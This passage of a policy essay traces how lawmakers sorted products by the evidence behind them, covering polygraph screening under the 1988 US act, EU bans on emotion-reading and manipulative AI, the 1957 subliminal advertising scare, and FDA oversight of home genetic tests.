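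The scandal helped the Medical Device Amendments through Congress in 1976, but it did not produce their central idea. A government committee under the heart specialist Theodore Cooper had already proposed in September 1970, before Robins began selling the Shield nationally, that the amount of proof should depend on the risk. The committee had found reports of more than 700 deaths linked to devices over ten years, most of them involving artificial heart valves. The amendments followed its plan and created three classes:

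- **Class I** covers simple products such as bandages, for which general rules on labelling and manufacture are enough.
- **Class II** covers products of moderate risk, such as powered wheelchairs, which also have to meet specific standards.
- **Class III** covers products that support life or could cause serious harm, such as heart valves, whose makers generally need premarket approval based on evidence that the device is safe and effective.

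A bandage maker therefore doesn't have to pay for clinical trials, a cost that would push many useful but cheap products off the market. But a new device like the Shield needs evidence before anyone can sell it.

Congress left a large gap by letting a company avoid full premarket approval if it showed that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one on sale before the amendments, even if nobody had ever tested the older device. For years, many Class III devices could also reach the market this way, until the FDA required evidence for each type in turn.

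## How did the law sort uses of lie detectors and emotion-reading AI by the evidence for them?

The drug and device laws determined which products companies could sell, but Congress left the polygraph, or lie detector, on the market and restricted how employers could use it. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 banned most tests of job applicants, for which there was almost no evidence that they worked, and allowed tests in investigations of a particular loss, for which there was some. The evidence does not explain the Act's exemptions for governments, security firms and drug companies. In 2024 the European Union adopted a similar rule for software marketed as able to read emotions, banning it at work and in education but not elsewhere.

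### What a polygraph measures

While an examiner asks questions, a polygraph records blood pressure with a cuff on the arm, breathing with tubes around the chest and abdomen, and sweat with electrodes on two fingers. Hardly anyone disputes that it records these things accurately. But the Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), a review by an agency that advised Congress on science, noted that no known bodily response is unique to lying. Anger, fear and embarrassment can produce the same responses, so the examiner has to infer whether someone is lying by comparing reactions to different questions.

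According to the most widely accepted theory, the polygraph detects the fear of getting caught. The test may therefore flag an honest person who is afraid that nobody will believe him and miss a liar who stays calm. The theory also explains why examiners begin with a long interview, in which they exaggerate the machine's powers to persuade the subject that any lie will be obvious.

Examiners investigating a crime generally compare a person's reaction to a question about the crime ("Did you take the money from the safe?") with their reaction to a control question, a vague question that almost everyone would have to answer yes to, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" An innocent person should worry more about the control question, and a guilty one more about the money. Most tests of job applicants used a cruder method that compared reactions to questions about honesty with reactions to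 neutral ones, such as what day of the week it was. But an honest applicant also has more reason to be nervous about a question on theft than about a neutral one.

### Two million tests a year

Estimates of the polygraph's accuracy varied widely. Before 1983, six reviews of the research had put it at between 64 and 98 per cent. The American Polygraph Association, the examiners' largest professional body, later cited 80 studies with results between 80 and 98 per cent. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that supporters conceded that most of this research tested people about specific events, but argued that screening tests record the same bodily responses, so there was no reason to expect them to be much less accurate.

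The overclaim lay in extending the polygraph from investigations to hiring. David Raskin, a psychologist who studied the polygraph and thought well of it, told a Senate hearing in the late 1970s that it was 90 per cent accurate in criminal investigations but might be "no better than flipping a coin" in employment. *Polygraph Testing of Employees in Private Industry* (Liddicoat, 1985) gives two reasons for the difference. A suspect can refuse the test, while an applicant who refuses may lose the job, and employers tend to ask vague questions because they are trying to predict future behaviour.

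Employers bought the tests anyway. The Commerce Department estimated that employee theft cost businesses $40 billion to $50 billion a year, and a polygraph was cheaper than a thorough background check. The association said that about 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, used the polygraph. By 1988 examiners were giving more than two million tests a year, most of them for private employers, according to *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the report on the bill by the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources. Many workplace tests lasted no more than 15 minutes. The lawyer F. Lee Bailey, a well-known advocate of the polygraph, told the committee that these were not polygraph tests and that a proper one took several hours.

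The market was unlikely to correct this. Employers paid for the test, but applicants suffered from its mistakes. An employer who turned away an honest person would almost never find out, so employers could not easily judge the test's accuracy even after using it. Applicants who believed in the machine sometimes confessed, and one noted examiner called it "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod". These confessions could make the test seem to work well.

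### What the 1983 review found

In February 1983 a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment to assess the scientific evidence on polygraph testing. The committee was concerned about the federal government's own use of the machine, not its use in shops and warehouses. The question became more pressing in March, when President Ronald Reagan authorised agencies to require polygraph tests when investigating leaks of classified information. In October his administration announced that agencies could also use the tests to screen employees with access to highly classified material.

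The Office found 10 polygraph studies of real cases and 14 laboratory simulations that met minimum scientific standards and used control questions. In the real cases, examiners correctly identified an average of 86 per cent of guilty people and 76 per cent of innocent ones. They wrongly judged an average of 19 per cent of innocent people to be deceptive, though the rate ranged from 0 to 75 per cent between studies. The laboratory results were worse, and examiners correctly identified only 64 per cent of guilty subjects. The Office concluded that the polygraph did better than chance in criminal investigations but made significant errors.

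Even the better accuracy figures may be too high, because some of the field studies relied on confessions to establish who was guilty. Examiners have the most reason to press for a confession from someone who has just failed the test, so a liar who passed might never have been counted.

The Office found only four relevant studies of polygraph screening, and none showed that it worked. One measured whether different examiners read the charts the same way, but examiners can agree and all be wrong. Another tested students with questions unrelated to security. A third, a survey for the Director of Central Intelligence, found that the polygraph was the most productive method of background investigation, but the survey measured usefulness, not accuracy. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) said it had classified research that supported its tests, but the Office did not review that research.

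### How a 95 per cent accurate test can be wrong half the time

The Office of Technology Assessment also explained why screening would cause trouble even if the machine worked very well. In an example from *Conclusions*, the last chapter of its review, an examiner tests 1,000 people, 50 of whom are lying, and the test correctly identifies 95 per cent of the liars and 95 per cent of the truthful people.

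- It catches 0.95 × 50, or about 47, of the liars.
- It also flags 0.05 × 950, or about 47, of the truthful people.

Half of the people it flags are therefore innocent. An employer who rejects all of them rejects one honest applicant for every liar.

The Senate committee repeated the figure of 47 innocent people in 1988 but left out the assumption that 5 per cent of those tested were lying. That assumption hardly affects the number of innocent people flagged, which would be 50 if nobody lied, but it greatly affects how likely it is that someone who fails the test is lying. If only one person in 1,000 is guilty, as might be true of spies in a government laboratory, the same test flags about 50 innocent people and the one guilty person. A test with 99 per cent accuracy would still flag 10 innocent people.

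If the police have already narrowed down the suspects so that half of those they test are guilty, then out of 1,000 suspects the test flags 475 guilty people and 25 innocent ones. That means 95 per cent of the people it flags are guilty. Congress therefore had a reason to treat investigations and screening differently even if the machine was equally accurate in both.

An accuracy of 95 per cent was also higher than the average in studies of real cases. At the average error rates in those studies, if 5 per cent of people were lying, the test would flag about 43 liars and 181 truthful people in every 1,000 tested, so fewer than one in five of those who failed would have lied. One witness told the Senate committee that at least 400,000 honest workers a year were wrongly labelled deceptive and suffered for it at work. That is about a fifth of two million tests, which fits the average false positive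 rate in the field studies. The committee gave a more cautious estimate, that the bill would save between 100,000 and 300,000 people from wrongly losing a job opportunity.

### What Congress banned and what it allowed

The committee sorted polygraph tests by purpose. About 70 per cent were given to job applicants, 15 per cent to randomly chosen employees, and 15 per cent to employees during the investigation of a particular incident. The committee found some evidence of validity only for the tests given in investigations. It also found no sign that businesses lost more to theft in states that had already banned the polygraph, which suggested that a ban would cost employers little.

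State bans were easy to avoid. One man applied for a sales job in Maryland, where employers could not require a lie detector test, and declined to take one. The company told him it would assign him to a store in Virginia, where he would have to take it. He took the test in Maryland, from a Virginia examiner. At the hearing, the company testified proudly that nobody had ever found it in violation of Maryland law.

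The federal Act took effect on 27 December 1988 (text in American Polygraph Association, 1988). It forbids private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, to use the results of one, or to punish anyone for refusing. Employers who break it face fines of up to $10,000, and workers can sue.

The main exception covers an ongoing investigation into a loss such as theft or sabotage. The employer must show that the employee had access to the missing property, reasonably suspect that person, and explain both in a signed statement before the test. The test must last at least 90 minutes, which rules out the quick version that Bailey criticised, and an examiner may not conduct more than five a day. The employee can see the questions in advance and stop at any time, and the examiner may not ask about religion, race, politics, sex or trade unions. The employer cannot dismiss someone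 on the test result alone, but the additional evidence can include whatever justified the test.

Congress defined a "lie detector" mainly by its purpose. The term covers the polygraph, voice stress analysers and any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give an opinion on whether a person is honest. The Senate committee wanted the definition to include devices that companies "might" sell as lie detectors in the future. The ban's exceptions for private employers apply only to the polygraph, so these employers cannot use a voice stress analyser even in a theft investigation.

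The Act's definition of a lie detector does not cover questionnaires. The committee left out written psychological tests because it had heard few complaints about them, but a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the tests worked. Senator Dan Quayle, who opposed the bill, said the sponsors could surely have found complaints if they had looked. Cross (1989) reports in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* that the ban eliminated 85 per cent of existing tests and that employers began exploring alternatives, including pencil-and-paper tests. That figure is probably the sum of the committee's 70 and 15 per cent, and so reflects what the Act prohibited more than what employers actually stopped doing.

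### Exemptions that the evidence did not justify

The Act does not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers. It also lets the federal government test many defence and intelligence contractors. Security firms may test applicants who would guard places such as power stations or valuables such as cash. Companies that make or sell controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to the drugs.

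These are mostly screening tests, which have the least evidence behind them. Nobody had shown that polygraphs work better on applicants for security jobs than on applicants for grocery jobs. The law also protects these applicants less, because an employer can use the test as a reason to reject them as long as it isn't the only reason.

The committee defended the exemption for governments by arguing that the Constitution gives public employees protections that private employees lack. For intelligence contractors, it cited national security and noted that the Defense Department had strict rules on testing. Quayle called this a double standard, asking why the polygraph was reliable enough for certain defence contractors but not for drug manufacturers. The final Act included an exemption for drug manufacturers too. This treated employers more equally, but the tests were no more accurate than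 before.

A better argument for the exemptions is that a thief in a pharmacy or a spy in an intelligence agency can do far more harm than a thief in a shoe shop, so it may be worth turning away more honest people to catch the thief or spy. But high stakes also make it more dangerous to trust a liar who passes the test. The Office had warned that even a small rate of such errors could have very serious consequences for national security.

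The exemptions look more like concessions made to pass the law. The House had voted for a ban with exceptions for two industries, while the Senate committee wanted to distinguish only between types of test. The final law combined the two. The polygraph association blamed the Act on trade unions, which it said had lobbied incessantly and accepted the industry exceptions as a compromise. The association was an interested party, but its account is plausible. Unions had already won laws in more than twenty states, and members of Congress had introduced almost 50 bills since the early 1970s, without a disaster prompting the final vote.

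Unions therefore seem to have provided much of the pressure for the law, while the scientific evidence helped determine which tests it still allowed. The evidence also won over some employers. Eight business groups, including associations of bankers, railways and restaurants, opposed the House bill but supported the Senate committee's version, which kept the tests they could best defend.

### The examiners' case and the government's own tests

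The examiners wanted better training and licensing instead of a ban. Employers added that the threat of a test deterred theft and that innocent workers could use one to clear themselves. The committee found both arguments plausible and thought that allowing tests after a specific loss would preserve both benefits.

The intelligence agencies defended the polygraph differently. The National Security Agency told the Office that what people said before and after the questions mattered most, and that it did not use the polygraph to separate truth from deception as criminal investigators did. On this view, the machine is useful because it encourages admissions, and its accuracy hardly matters. But it encourages them only as long as people believe it can detect their lies, so the benefit depends on an exaggerated claim about its accuracy.

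The National Academy of Sciences reached a similar conclusion in its 2002 review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, published as a book in 2003. As Cumming summarises it, the Academy accepted that screening might deter spies and produce confessions, but attributed this to beliefs about the test rather than its accuracy. It found only one study with relevant evidence on real pre-employment tests, and that study was flawed. Tests about specific incidents did much better than chance, "though well below perfection". For the Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories, it concluded that any way of scoring the test would either accuse too many loyal employees or miss too many serious threats. It also worried that spies could learn to beat the test.

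The department had started screening about 800 employees in 1999, after reports that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets. Congress expanded the programme to 13,000 people that autumn. In October 2006, four years after the Academy's review, the department stopped testing applicants and employees without a specific cause, though selection for a random security evaluation counted as a specific cause. This brought it most of the way to the rule Congress had imposed on private employers 18 years earlier. Other agencies, including the CIA, still considered screening useful.

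### Software that claims to read emotions

The company HireVue sold a newer tool for judging applicants, software that analysed recorded video interviews and scored each person's "employability". In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, filed a complaint about it with the FTC. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, more than 700 employers used the assessments, which HireVue said would reveal an applicant's "cognitive ability", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". Facial expressions accounted for 10 to 30 per cent of the score. Applicants could not see their scores or find out how the software had calculated them.

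EPIC accused HireVue of deception, but mainly for denying that it used facial recognition. A separate charge of unfairness covered the lack of proof that the software worked. EPIC missed an opportunity to use the substantiation rule, which would have let it ask more directly what evidence HireVue had when it claimed that a face on video reveals emotional intelligence.

In January 2021 HireVue announced that it would stop analysing faces, saying that the technology "wasn't worth the concern". But EPIC (2021) noted that the company would still analyse applicants' speech, intonation and behaviour. Public criticism had removed the most notorious feature but had largely left in place the broader claim that software could judge character from a recording.

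By then, scientists had challenged the theory behind such products. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, explains that emotion recognition usually relies on "Basic Emotion Theory", the idea that each emotion has a uniform outward expression. Sharma cites work that rejects this idea, including a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. If the critics are right, angry people do not reliably scowl, people who scowl are often not angry, and the pattern varies between cultures. Emotion recognition also shares a problem with the polygraph. A camera may measure a scowl perfectly without showing what caused it, just as the polygraph's cuff measures blood pressure without showing why it rose.

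Better software can measure a scowl more accurately, but it cannot recover information that the face does not contain. Progress in AI is therefore less relevant here than it might seem, although a system that also had information about the person and the situation would have more evidence to use.

### The European ban

The first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, would have required companies that used emotion recognition to tell people about it and to protect their data. Critics answered that these rules could legitimise a technology with little scientific basis. Telling people about a test does little to help them if the test doesn't work. A coalition of advocacy groups campaigned for a ban, and the final Act included a partial one.

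The Act bans the sale and use of AI for detecting emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 44*, the official explanatory text, gives lawmakers' two reasons for the ban. The first is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions, including their "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". The second is the "imbalance of power in the context of work or education", where an employee or a pupil can rarely refuse.

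The ban applies to inferring feelings, not to every analysis of a face. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines allow software to detect that a worker is smiling but not to infer that the worker is happy, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities could enforce it from August 2025 but had announced no action by February 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission then announced wider enforcement of the Act, including its prohibitions, from August 2026. The EU also amended the Act in 2026 but kept the ban, which is still listed among the prohibited practices in the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*. The Act classes emotion recognition in other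 settings as "high-risk", which means that it is legal but subject to extra rules. The amendment postponed those rules until December 2027.

### Does the ban follow the logic of the polygraph law?

The law sorted these uses partly by the evidence. The laws on lie detectors and emotion-reading AI both restrict a use of the technology but leave the technology legal, and both protect people who cannot easily refuse a test that may be wrong about them. In each case, organised groups pressed for a ban on behalf of the people tested, and their best argument was the scientific criticism.

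Congress allowed polygraph tests after a theft because there was some evidence that they worked, but the recital contains no evidence that emotion recognition is more accurate in a clinic than in an office. The medical exception makes more sense as a judgment about consequences. A therapist can check a reading by asking the patient how he feels, but an employer who misreads an applicant hires someone else.

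The scientific argument also cannot explain why the ban covers only work and education. If software cannot tell whether a cashier is angry, it cannot tell whether a customer is either, yet a shop may use it on the customer. The imbalance of power at work and in education better explains the ban's limits, but by that reasoning the ban should also cover police and border guards, and it does not. In 2018 the EU itself began testing iBorderCtrl, a system meant to detect lies from travellers' tiny facial movements. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* reports that the EU's highest court refused in 2023 to release documents about the project, citing commercial interests. As with the polygraph, governments kept more freedom to use the technology than they allowed employers.

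Both definitions also leave out similar products. The American Act would seem to cover a computer that scores an applicant's voice for honesty, but not one that scores it for "emotional intelligence". The European ban covers the inference of emotions, so a vendor might avoid it by claiming to measure personality or suitability for the job instead, though the product would still face the rules for high-risk hiring software.

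Unlike the drug law of 1962, neither law lets a company get its product approved by producing good evidence. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of banned practices needs amending. But a company that built an emotion detector that worked in job interviews could not sell it for that purpose until the EU changed the Act.

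## What happens when lawmakers believe a false claim?

Unlike the EU lawmakers who restricted emotion-reading software partly because they doubted that it worked, American congressmen became alarmed about subliminal advertising in 1957 because they feared it was effective. The claim that it worked was soon discredited, but the rules against the technique remained. Those rules have probably done little harm, since hardly anyone had a legitimate use for hidden messages on television. The fear may have done more harm than the rules, because it helped to spread the claim.

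### The cinema in Fort Lee

A subliminal message is too brief or too faint for people to notice. Messaris's book review, *Lawrence R. Samuel, Freud on Madison Avenue*, dates the scare over these messages to 12 September 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary held a press conference. Vicary said he had tested them at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history published by the American advertising agencies' trade association, he claimed to have flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Hungry? Eat Popcorn" for 1/3000 of a second at a time during the film *Picnic*. Popcorn sales had supposedly risen by 57.5 per cent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 per cent.

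Vicary released few details and never published the study in a scientific journal. He also had no control group, such as showings of the same film without the messages. Cinema sales depend on the weather and the audience, so a rise alone is weak evidence that the messages caused it. Other researchers tried to repeat the result and failed. Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* reports that Vicary conceded in a 1962 interview with the trade paper *Advertising Age* that his data were "too small to be meaningful".

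The test may not have taken place. Appel writes that Vicary admitted fabricating the results and that some critics doubted he had run any experiment. The trade magazine B&T, which swaps the two sales figures, reports that the cinema's manager told *Motion Picture Daily* the experiment had had no impact, which implies that somebody ran one. Vicary's remark about too little data implies the same, though he might also have said that if he had invented everything. Whether he was a fraud or just a bad researcher, he overclaimed, because he announced a large effect without evidence that could support it.

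### Broadcasters acted before the government

Vance Packard's best-seller *The Hidden Persuaders* had just accused advertisers of manipulating people's minds, so the public was ready to believe Vicary. Time reported that two companies were soon selling the technique. It also reported that John Doerfer, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had assured an outraged Utah congressman, William Dawson, that the agency was investigating whether television already used the technique.

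One station, WTWO in Bangor, Maine, had spent two months flashing "WRITE W-TWO" at its viewers, according to Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking*, a trade report of 25 November 1957. The message filled one frame in a loop of 250 and appeared about every 11 seconds. The station ran it on Monday, Wednesday and Friday of one week and planned to run it on Tuesday and Thursday of the next, to see whether more letters arrived. This design was better than Vicary's because it gave the station something to compare. "We can't yet tell if it does anything," the station's president said. The same report says the congressmen worried less about messages selling popcorn than about the chance that somebody would sneak a candidate's name into voters' minds.

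By then the broadcasters' trade association had already intervened. More than 300 stations subscribed to its voluntary television code, and on 13 November the board in charge of the code asked them to refer any proposal for subliminal messages to it. Until it had reviewed the matter, "experimentation or use of the process should not be permitted", in the words of the resolution that Broadcasting Telecasting's *NARTB Warns on SP, 'Horror'* (1957) printed. This was a request to wait. The permanent ban by the networks and the association followed in June 1958, according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*

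The broadcasters had a good commercial reason to avoid hidden messages. According to *The Subliminal*, their leaders saw that the growing stigma would probably cancel out any gains. Viewers could not tell which station was hiding messages, so a single offender could have made them suspicious of every channel. The stations also gave up very little, because nobody had shown that the messages sold anything.

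On 13 January 1958 Vicary's company demonstrated its equipment to congressmen, the FCC and reporters by flashing "Eat Popcorn" during a television programme. Appel quotes the trade magazine *Printer's Ink*, which observed that the officials had gone to see something they were not supposed to see, had not seen it, and "seemed satisfied". One senator joked that he wanted a hot dog. The demonstration could not have settled anything, because viewers cannot see a hidden message whether or not it works.

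The company also tried to reassure politicians. Its representatives said that subliminal advertising could not make a Republican vote Democrat but "could be used to get out the vote", according to *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a 1982–83 law review note. This was another unsupported claim about what the technology could do, and it was unlikely to reassure politicians, since turnout can decide close elections.

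Lawmakers believed the claim enough to demand an investigation, and their interest put pressure on broadcasters. But Congress did not pass a ban, and the first working rule came from the industry.

### A rule that no longer needed the claim

The FCC issued its formal statement on 24 January 1974, more than eleven years after Vicary's admission. In 1957 the agency was only looking into the technique, although Time later reported that FCC policy had forbidden it since that year.

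The 1974 statement followed a real attempt to use hidden messages. At Christmas 1973 the FCC and the FTC received complaints about a television commercial that flashed the words "GET IT" to sell a toy called Husker-Du. The advertiser blamed "an exuberant but misguided young man" at the production company. That year Wilson Bryan Key also published *Subliminal Seduction*, which claimed that advertisers routinely hid sexual images in pictures of things like ice cubes. The FCC answered that subliminal techniques were deceptive and "contrary to the public interest".

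That reasoning does not depend on Vicary's claim. The FCC says in its public manual on broadcasting that subliminal material is wrong "regardless of whether it is effective", because its makers intend it to deceive. No later experiment can undermine a rule based on that intent. FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* shows the 1974 notice still listed in the federal rulebook in January 2025.

Other countries have similar rules. Britain's Communications Act 2003 requires the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, to set standards against techniques that exploit "the possibility" of influencing people's minds without their being fully aware of it. With that wording, Parliament avoided saying that such techniques work. Australia's commercial television stations put a ban in their industry code. EU television law has forbidden subliminal techniques in advertising since 1989.

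### The EU's ban for AI systems

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, only if they meet two conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided. The distortion must also cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025.

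The first draft of this ban, in 2021, covered only subliminal techniques. Lawmakers later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, so it now also covers tricks that people can see and hear. The Act does not mention the scare of 1957, and lawmakers had newer reasons to worry about manipulation, such as online services that adapt to each user.

Vicary's story helps show how far the ban reaches. Suppose an AI system had run his projector and his sales figures had been true. Some people would have bought popcorn they did not otherwise want, which may count as distorted behaviour but is hardly significant harm. The AI Act would therefore probably allow the practice that caused the panic, although EU television law would still forbid it in a broadcast advertisement.

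### Do subliminal messages do anything?

The collapse of one man's claim does not justify the statement by the fact-checking site Snopes that subliminal advertising "never worked". Psychologists have often found that a word shown too briefly to notice can speed up people's responses to a related word a moment later. In 2006 Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus flashed the name of a soft drink, Lipton Ice, at students during a computer task. Thirsty students were more likely to choose that drink just afterwards, while the flashes made little difference to the others.

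Those experiments were small, and the students made their choices in a laboratory within minutes. An advertiser needs the effect to last until the customer reaches a shop, and to work on people who are half watching and have seen dozens of other advertisements. Tests outside the laboratory have had poor results. In 1958 two Indiana University researchers superimposed "WATCH FRANK EDWARDS" on a station's nightly film and found no sign that it persuaded anyone. A Canadian programme flashed a hidden message telling viewers to telephone 352 times in half an hour, but calls did not rise. When the programme asked viewers to guess the message, nobody got it right, but almost half of those who wrote in said they had felt hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn.

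Psychologists disagree about how well subliminal advertising works. A panel at the American Psychological Association's 1958 convention found no "visible danger to the general public" and saw little chance that the techniques would ever be effective. Fifty years later Matthew Erdelyi, a psychologist at Brooklyn College, told Discover that new studies continued to suggest they could be. The evidence supports small, brief effects on people who already want something like the product, but not the claimed 57.5 per cent rise in popcorn sales.

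### How critics helped to sell the claim

The reaction to Vicary was criti-hype, which means accepting a seller's claims and being alarmed by them. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discusses the essay in which Lee Vinsel described it. A seller says that his machine can make people buy popcorn, and a critic replies that it could make them vote for a dictator. Both assume that the machine works, even though they seem to disagree, and the critic's alarm sounds like independent confirmation. According to Appel, the headlines of 1957 brought Vicary a lot of consulting income.

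*First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* appeared two decades after Vicary's admission, yet it asserts that hidden messages "infest print advertising to the saturation point" and calls for a ban on almost all of them except in clinics. It also repeats the sales claims of Hal Becker, who charged $4,800 a year for a box that mixed "I am honest. I will not steal" into the music played in shops. The note mentions clinical experiments and two failed television messages, but it suggests that the most compelling evidence that the technique works may be the advertising industry's spending on it.

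This is weak evidence even if the spending was real, since employers had bought millions of polygraph tests without knowing whether they worked on job applicants. And the spending may not have been real. In 1994 Martha Rogers and Christine Seiler surveyed people who made, commissioned or placed advertisements. Appel reports that they concluded the industry did not use subliminal messages. People in advertising had an obvious motive to deny using them, but nobody seems to have produced good evidence that the practice was ever common.

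The public nevertheless went on believing that subliminal advertising worked. By the 1980s more than 80 per cent of Americans surveyed had heard of it, and roughly 70 per cent of those thought it increased sales. Officials were also willing to try it. The FCC made an emergency exception to let a station, reportedly KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas, broadcast a hidden police message urging a murderer to "CONTACT THE CHIEF", but the appeal did not work.

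Sharma warns campaigners against repeating this mistake with AI. For example, if they argue only about whether emotion-reading software is biased, they concede that it can read emotions. But a frightening claim can be true even if the seller profits from the fear, so calling it criti-hype does not refute it. The same is true of AI labs' warnings about their own models. Readers who dismiss every alarming claim as hype make the same mistake as Vicary's critics, who did not ask whether the evidence supported his claim.

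### Is it worth banning something that hardly works?

The best defence of the bans is that they restrict little and enforce a principle most people hold. *Advertising, Subliminal* observes that the public tolerates ordinary advertisements as unavoidable but would probably demand a law against even an attempt at subliminal advertising. A ban would also already be in place if somebody found a method that worked. The American rule did not restrict laboratories, clinics or film-makers, such as those who put nearly invisible death masks into *The Exorcist*. It did not cover cinemas either, where the story began, because the FCC regulates broadcasters.

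Snopes argues the opposite, that officials spent a great deal of time, money and effort protecting people from something harmless. This looks overstated for the FCC, whose known work amounts to an inquiry, a demonstration and a short notice. It is harder to estimate how much attention the false claim drew away from real problems. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel complains that scholars who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped product instead of anything now hurting people. Congressmen who worried in 1957 that hidden messages could sway votes could have asked about visible advertising, which certainly did influence elections, though nobody knows whether they would have done so without the false claim.

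If people take a ban as proof that a product works, the ban can also damage the regulator's credibility or increase the seller's. The FCC's manual reduces that risk by leaving open whether hidden messages work. Its approach suits hidden messages because they are clearly defined and an investigator only has to find the frame. It would suit manipulation in general much less well, because much lawful advertising, from background music to the smell of bread in a supermarket, tries to influence people without their noticing. The AI Act covers this wider range of techniques, so it needs its conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm. The drawback is that officials must show that a technique changes what people do, or that its maker meant it to, and also that harm is likely. They would probably be unable to show this for a message as weak as Vicary's.

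## Why did genetic tests have to prove their claims when supplements did not?

Health products have more defenders than hidden messages on television did, and the number of people who wanted a product strongly influenced whether its sellers had to prove their claims. The law on medical devices already covered genetic tests, and by 2013 only one large company still sold them directly to the public. Supplement sellers had millions of loyal customers, and in 1994 they won a law that let them make many health claims without approval. It was less clear whether the FDA could regulate blood-testing laboratories. The agency said it had authority over their tests but seldom used it, and when it tried to in 2024, a court ruled that it had none.

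### Forty DNA tests and five donors

From 2007, companies sold home DNA tests that told customers their risk of common diseases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four of these companies undercover. *Direct-To-Consumer Genetic Tests* (Kutz, 2010) reports that investigators bought ten tests from each company, at $299 to $999 a test. Five donors each sent every company two samples, one with their true personal details and one with false details, such as the wrong age or race.

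The investigators then compared the predictions for 15 diseases. Even when the companies had a donor's true details, they disagreed about that donor's risk for 9 to 12 of the 15. A 48-year-old man was told that his risk of prostate cancer was below average, average or above average, depending on the company. Another man had used a pacemaker for 13 years to treat an irregular heartbeat, but two companies told him that his risk of that condition was below average.

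The case of the man with the pacemaker proves little, since some people at low risk fall ill anyway. The companies' conflicting predictions are better evidence, because they were based on the same DNA. Each company had picked its own genetic markers, or places where people's DNA differs, from published research. One used 5 markers for prostate cancer and another used 18. The laboratories may have read the DNA correctly, but the science did not yet support the predictions. One expert said the companies would do better to ask customers for their family history and throw out the DNA.

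The GAO stressed that this was not a rigorous study, and sorting risks into three categories can make a small difference look like a contradiction. But buyers saw much the same thing the investigators did, and all four companies claimed their own test was the best. According to the trade magazine MM+M, the FDA's head of devices, Jeffrey Shuren, said at the hearing on the results that the agency should have acted sooner.

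### The order to 23andMe

By November 2013 the Californian company 23andMe was the only substantial firm left in the business, according to Stanford Law School's *The FDA Drops an Anvil on 23andMe* (2013). It offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions as a "first step in prevention". In a warning letter, *23andMe, Inc. 11/22/13* (2013), the FDA ordered the company to stop marketing the service until it had authorisation.

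Legally, a product intended for diagnosing or preventing disease is a medical device, and a new type of device belongs to the highest risk class unless the FDA decides otherwise. The agency therefore did not have to show that any result was wrong or that anyone had been harmed. Instead, it described possible harms. A woman wrongly told she had a BRCA gene variant that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer might have needless surgery. A customer who misread a result about the blood thinner warfarin might change the dose and suffer a clot or a bleed.

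The FDA had been discussing the evidence with 23andMe since July 2009, in more than 14 meetings and hundreds of emails. The company applied for clearance of several uses in 2012 but did not supply the further information the agency asked for. It stopped communicating with the agency in May 2013 and then started advertising on television. The FDA complained that after more than five years of sales it still had no assurance that the tests worked, though it had not said they were inaccurate. 23andMe (2013) conceded that it had not met the agency's expectations on "timeline and communication", but did not concede that its tests were inaccurate.

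### How special controls work

23andMe returned to the health market in stages. In February 2015 the FDA authorised its test for carriers of Bloom syndrome, a rare disorder that children develop only if they inherit a faulty gene from both parents. In April 2017 the agency authorised reports on the genetic risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's disease and late-onset Alzheimer's. This was a smaller change than it looked, because the FDA had already offered, in discussions before the 2013 letter, to consider a lower risk class for some uses. AJMC's *FDA to Permit Marketing of Direct-to-Consumer Tests for Genetic Health Risks* (2017) nevertheless called it "a reversal of previous policy".

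The lower class came with "special controls", which are requirements written for one type of device. A company that meets them does not need full premarket approval. For genetic risk tests, the FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017) requires a company to do the following:

1. Compare its results with those of an established sequencing method. They must agree at least 99 per cent of the time for each variant, and the company has to leave out any variant that falls short.
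2. Show from scientific evidence that each variant is linked to the disease.
3. Try out the reports on a varied group of people who have never used the test. At least 90 per cent of their answers must be correct on each main point, such as what the test cannot detect.
4. Publish the evidence online and explain the test's limits to buyers. If a disease is grave and has little or no treatment, customers must be able to decline that result.

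23andMe checked the accuracy of its Bloom syndrome test on 123 samples at two laboratories and 105 at two others, and tested understanding on 302 people, according to ESMO's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Direct to Consumer Genetic Carrier Test*.

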